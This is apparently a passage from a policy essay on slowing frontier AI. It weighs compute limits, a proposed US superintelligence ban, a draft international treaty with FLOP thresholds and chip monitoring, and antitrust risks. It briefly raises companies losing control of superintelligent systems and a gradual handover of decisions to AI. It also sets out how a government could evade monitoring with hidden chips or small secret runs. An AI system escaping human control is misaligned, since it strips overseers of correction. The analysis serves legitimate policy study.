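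A more serious difficulty is that perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. They were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Anthropic objects that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the slowdown to look for better training methods.

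Regulators could limit how companies use their computing power. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else. An auditor could check these shares without deciding whether a model was dangerous.

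They also suggest limiting companies to models at least nine months old for AI research, a much stricter version of Amodei's waiting period. In the long term, they would prefer independent assessors to estimate each company's risk and enforce a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that maximum would pose a risk of more than 11% over a year. That seems far too high for most people to accept, and no assessor can yet measure such a risk reliably.

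### How far one country can slow down

Amodei thinks good choices by companies and governments can make the risks "very small", and his November essay says little about agreements with other countries. Lifland expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. According to Parekh, Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

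If a country slows down alone and its rival's speed doesn't change, the time it gains before the rival catches up equals its lead. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and halves its speed while China continues as before. China catches up after 18 months, during which American companies make as much progress as they would normally make in nine, so the slowdown gains nine months. Stopping completely or slowing down by a tenth would also gain nine months.

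Nine months is less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. But China might slow down too, because Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less valuable methods to steal. If this cut China's speed by a quarter while American companies halved theirs, China would need three years to catch up, and the slowdown would gain 18 months. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, which could slow China's progress further.

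A domestic limit on how fast AI is developed could be worthwhile without a worldwide agreement, but it couldn't keep AI at a safe level indefinitely. It also wouldn't prevent a gradual handover of control, because a ministry could keep transferring decisions to the AI systems it already had while companies waited to build better ones.

The United States might pass such a law after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coldly. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

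Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points but doubts that careful management and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe. If Mowshowitz is right, companies could follow all of Amodei's rules and still lose control of what they built, though later than they would have without the rules.

### A ban in the United States

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress hasn't passed it. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

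The bill covers precursors because a ban on superintelligence alone might apply too late. Drunk-driving laws similarly forbid a measurable level of alcohol, so police don't have to wait for a crash. But scientists know fairly well how alcohol affects driving, whereas nobody knows which traits in an AI system would lead to superintelligence. A list of banned traits might be too short to catch the dangerous systems, or so long that it forbids many useful ones. The magazine Reason makes the second objection in the headline of its report on the bill, claiming the ban would "criminalize today's AI".

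A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would face the same difficulty, because Amodei and his colleagues have used AI for years for ordinary tasks such as writing code that filters training data. A law would have to specify how much of the research people must do themselves, or how well they must understand it.

Congress could enforce either ban against companies in the United States, which include most of the leading ones. But the ban wouldn't apply in China, so unless China slowed down too, it would gain about as much time as Chinese companies are behind American ones.

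Lifland would use this time to negotiate. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to reach an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is a better plan than hoping China follows the American example. But nine months is not much time, since governments took 28 months to agree on the Montreal Protocol after scientists reported the ozone hole.

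### How a treaty might work

The most detailed plan for a worldwide ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress toward superintelligence but keep existing AI available.

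The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No limit |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is 20 times the upper limit, so the treaty would ban training another model with that much compute.

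A limit on the size of training runs gets weaker as methods improve. If researchers every year halved the computing needed for a given ability, after five years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore also prohibits research into better AI algorithms, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. For example, a method for training one model on thousands of scattered computers would make large runs much easier to hide.

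To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what their owners did with them. New chips are easier to track because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. The draft would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, released in 2022, each of which can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

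*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a computing threshold can be a total number of operations or a number per second. A limit on the total is based on the size of a training run, while inspectors can use a limit on speed to identify which buildings to watch. The paper covers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether someone could get around an agreement by using ordinary processors or gaming graphics chips.

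Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, at least at first. That access isn't enough to enforce the ban on research, because a scientist can work out a better algorithm on a small computer or on paper. The draft therefore also relies on interviews and whistleblowers. This is its weakest part, because a government could gather 20 loyal researchers and ask them to keep quiet. Enforcing the ban this way would also give governments a reason to question scientists about what they were thinking, which many people would find disturbing.

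Hidden chips are easier to find when there are many of them. A government with 1,000 secret H100s running at half speed could reach the limit in a little over three weeks, perhaps before anyone noticed the chips were missing. A training run a thousand times larger would take the same chips more than 60 years. With 100,000 chips it would take under eight months, but the chips would use well over 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from satellites and spies. The treaty would therefore probably prevent a secret project on the scale of the largest today. It would be much less likely to prevent a small violation that relied on a brilliant new method.

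A country that broke the treaty would face sanctions, visa bans and similar pressure. That would deter many governments, but North Korea tested nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike. Such a threat might deter even a determined government, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of war the treaty was meant to make less likely.

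The treaty would need both the United States and China to join, but not every country. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and Trump still opposed global rules in November.

Even a successful treaty would not stop people from handing control to the systems they already have. Banks, armies and parliaments could use the models of 2026 for decades and grow more dependent on them. But those models would no longer be improving quickly, so legislators would have a far better chance of learning what went wrong and correcting it.

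### Delayed benefits and concentrated power

Slowing AI down would also delay whatever good it does. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of an illness that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how much such a delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction to save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a treaty postponed this by a year. Six million people would die because of the delay. Extinction would kill about eight billion, so the delay would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A 30-year delay would have to reduce it by more than 2.25 points.

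People who fear extinction will find either figure easy to accept, especially if they also care about future generations. But someone who thinks the treaty would only drive the dangerous work into secret laboratories would expect it to lead to millions of deaths without preventing any. Both sides agree that early cures are valuable, so they disagree mostly about whether the delay would make AI safer.

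Limits could also give too much power to the people who enforce them. A government with the power to block any model that poses an "unacceptable risk" might use it against a company that criticized the president. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk is so undeveloped, but he would still rather have the government make them than the companies. Fixed limits on computing power leave officials less room for abuse, because a court can check a number more easily than an opinion about danger.

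A treaty would concentrate power further, because a few governments would decide who could use large numbers of chips. Other countries might reasonably suspect that these governments would keep the most useful systems for themselves. The governments would have to share access to AI to persuade other countries to join, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology.

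Established companies could also benefit. If a law stopped everyone from training better models, the company with the best model at the time might keep its customers for years. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a startup could avoid the cost of compliance until it had nearly caught up. It would then face the same waiting period as Anthropic with much less money.

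### The lawsuit over slowing down

A company can delay its own model without anyone's permission, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with its competitors to delay their models together.

The heads of several other AI companies expressed support within hours of Amodei's September essay, according to Parekh. Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the subscribers treat the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

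The subscribers may struggle to prove there was an agreement. The US Supreme Court held in 2007 that competitors who merely behave alike haven't necessarily conspired, so it probably isn't enough that several executives praised the same essay. Companies can also lawfully join together to ask Congress for rules that bind them all.

If the companies did agree on a common limit, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In the 1970s an association of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and only Congress can make exceptions. Courts could reject the same defense for a private agreement to release weaker AI models more slowly.

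The two banks that dropped human approval could have agreed to keep it, but antitrust law makes such agreements between competitors risky. This gives AI companies a good reason to prefer legislation to voluntary coordination, since a company that obeys a limit set by Congress on the pace of development isn't colluding with its competitors.

Congress could also exempt companies from antitrust law only when they coordinate on safety, but they might use the exemption as cover to discuss prices or keep out new competitors. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could explain which safety measurements companies may share and which agreements the government wouldn't challenge. Customers could still sue, because American antitrust law allows private lawsuits.
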